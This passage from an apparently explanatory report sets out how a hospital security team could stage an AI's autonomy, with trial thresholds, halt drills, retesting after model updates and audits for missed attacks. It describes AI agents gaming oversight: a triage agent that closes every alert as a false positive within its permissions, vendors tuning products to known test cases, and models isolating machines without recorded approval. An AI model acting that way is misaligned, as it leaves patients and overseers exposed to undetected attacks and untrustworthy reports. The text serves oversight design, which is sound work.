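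None of this helps with irreversible actions. The group gets 10 requests a day to delete emails or kill a program. An auditor could check them all the next morning and find every mistake, but the evidence would still be gone. Ghanem limits the hypothesis to actions within an envelope. For irreversible actions, the group still needs an approver with enough time to review each request properly.

### A trial in three stages

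An AI new to the hospital should start by giving advice and earn further autonomy. *Trust, Then Autonomy* makes the same case for security AI and says each step should depend on accumulated evidence instead of the vendor's product plans. The table uses invented thresholds to show how the group could do this for isolating office laptops.

| Stage | Who acts | Move up if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
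| Advice (L1) | Analysts decide before they see the AI's proposal, then act themselves | After at least 30 days, no more than 12 of 1,000 checked proposals were wrong, and the AI found at least 95 of 100 planted attacks | More than 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong (end the trial) |
| Approval (L2) | The AI acts once an analyst approves | The AI meets the same conditions for another 30 days, and staff halt it within 60 seconds in three unannounced drills, one of them at night | More than 30 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, or reviewers caught fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors |
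| Limits (L3) | The AI acts within its envelope | No further stage; the accountable owner renews the permission every 90 days | An audit of 360 actions in a month found 8 or more errors, the AI found fewer than 90 of 100 planted attacks, it acted on a protected machine, or a halt drill failed |

The limit of 12 in 1,000 makes a poor system unlikely to pass. An AI that got 2% of its proposals wrong would have only about a 4% chance of passing, while one that got 1% wrong would have about an 80% chance. In a shorter trial with 50 proposals, the two would be hard to tell apart.

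The monthly audit's limit of 8 detected errors allows for chance variation. If 1% of actions are wrong and the auditor catches 80% of errors, the audit would reach the limit by chance less than once in eight years. If the error rate rose to 5%, it would reach the limit in about 97% of months. A month is too long to wait after a serious mistake, so a single action on a protected machine sends the AI back to L2.

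If reviewers do badly at the approval stage, the group should send them fewer requests or go back to advice until they can review properly. Their poor performance isn't a reason to skip approval and move to L3. The group should also write down all the thresholds before the trial starts, when nobody yet knows which ones the AI will narrowly miss.

In the advice stage, 80 laptop decisions a day at 10 minutes each take about 13 of the group's 69 analyst hours, so the group can test only one or two kinds of action at a time.

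### What forces a new test

Organizations grant an AI autonomy based on how a particular model has performed. Zeltser's summary for the SANS Institute therefore treats a significant change of model or version as a reason to reconsider how much autonomy the AI should have.

A hospital that switches models cannot assume its old instructions will have the same effect. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two companies' models draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial institution's SOC, then used a fixed program to check the plans against the SOC's rules. When the same written policy was added to the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. Most of the violations involved isolating or restoring a machine without recorded approval, which doesn't mean the action itself was wrong.

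The group should also retest after it changes the AI's instructions, detection rules or data sources, after it merges its network with another hospital's, and after the AI misses an attack. If several experienced analysts leave, the group should retest the reviewers.

A vendor may update its model every month, and if each update meant 30 days back at L2, the AI would never act alone for long. The group could instead keep 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and run the new version on them overnight. If it passes, it can move to the two-day trial on 20 laptops that the envelope already requires. If it fails, isolations go back to L2. The group should replace some of the cases regularly, because attacks change and a vendor that learns the cases could tune its product to them. The contract should also require the vendor to announce updates, or the group won't know when to test.

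### When speed hides missed attacks

Managers can see a gain in speed within days, but an attack that nobody noticed doesn't appear in any report. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* describes the extreme case of a triage agent that calls every alert a false positive. The agent would close alerts very quickly and would never trigger a rule that requires approval, because closing alerts is within its permissions.

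Real results can mislead in the same way. The abstract of Bono's phishing trial reports a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy and the gain in speed. It leaves out that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts on the attacks it had wrongly labelled "not malicious" missed far more of those attacks than analysts who didn't.

A random audit is unlikely to reveal such misses when attacks are rare. If the AI has wrongly closed one alert among 300,000, the auditor would have to read 285,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The group would do better to check closed alerts about servers and those where the AI's searches returned nothing, since the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed most attack alerts when that happened.

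Planted attacks are more informative because the group knows how many there were. Suppose the SOC found 80 of 100 planted attacks before it introduced the AI and finds 60 of 100 afterwards, while saving 10 analyst hours a day (all invented figures). The true fall is probably between 8 and 32 percentage points. With only 20 planted attacks in each period, a fall from 16 to 12 in the number found could easily be chance.

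If the group has a true attack about every eight days, finding 60% of attacks instead of 80% means missing about nine more a year. At the hypothetical salary of $100,000, the saved hours are worth about $175,000 a year, or $19,000 for each extra missed attack. If more than about one in 250 of those extra missed attacks led to a breach costing IBM's estimated average, the losses would exceed the savings.

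The group also shouldn't conclude much from a trial that revealed no missed attacks. In Mandiant's investigations, espionage went undetected for a median of 122 days, longer than the two 30-day stages combined. The group should keep its closed alerts for at least a year so that when the police or another hospital reports an intrusion, an analyst can check whether the AI closed an alert about it. The owner can then count that as a miss, even if the AI passed its trial months earlier.
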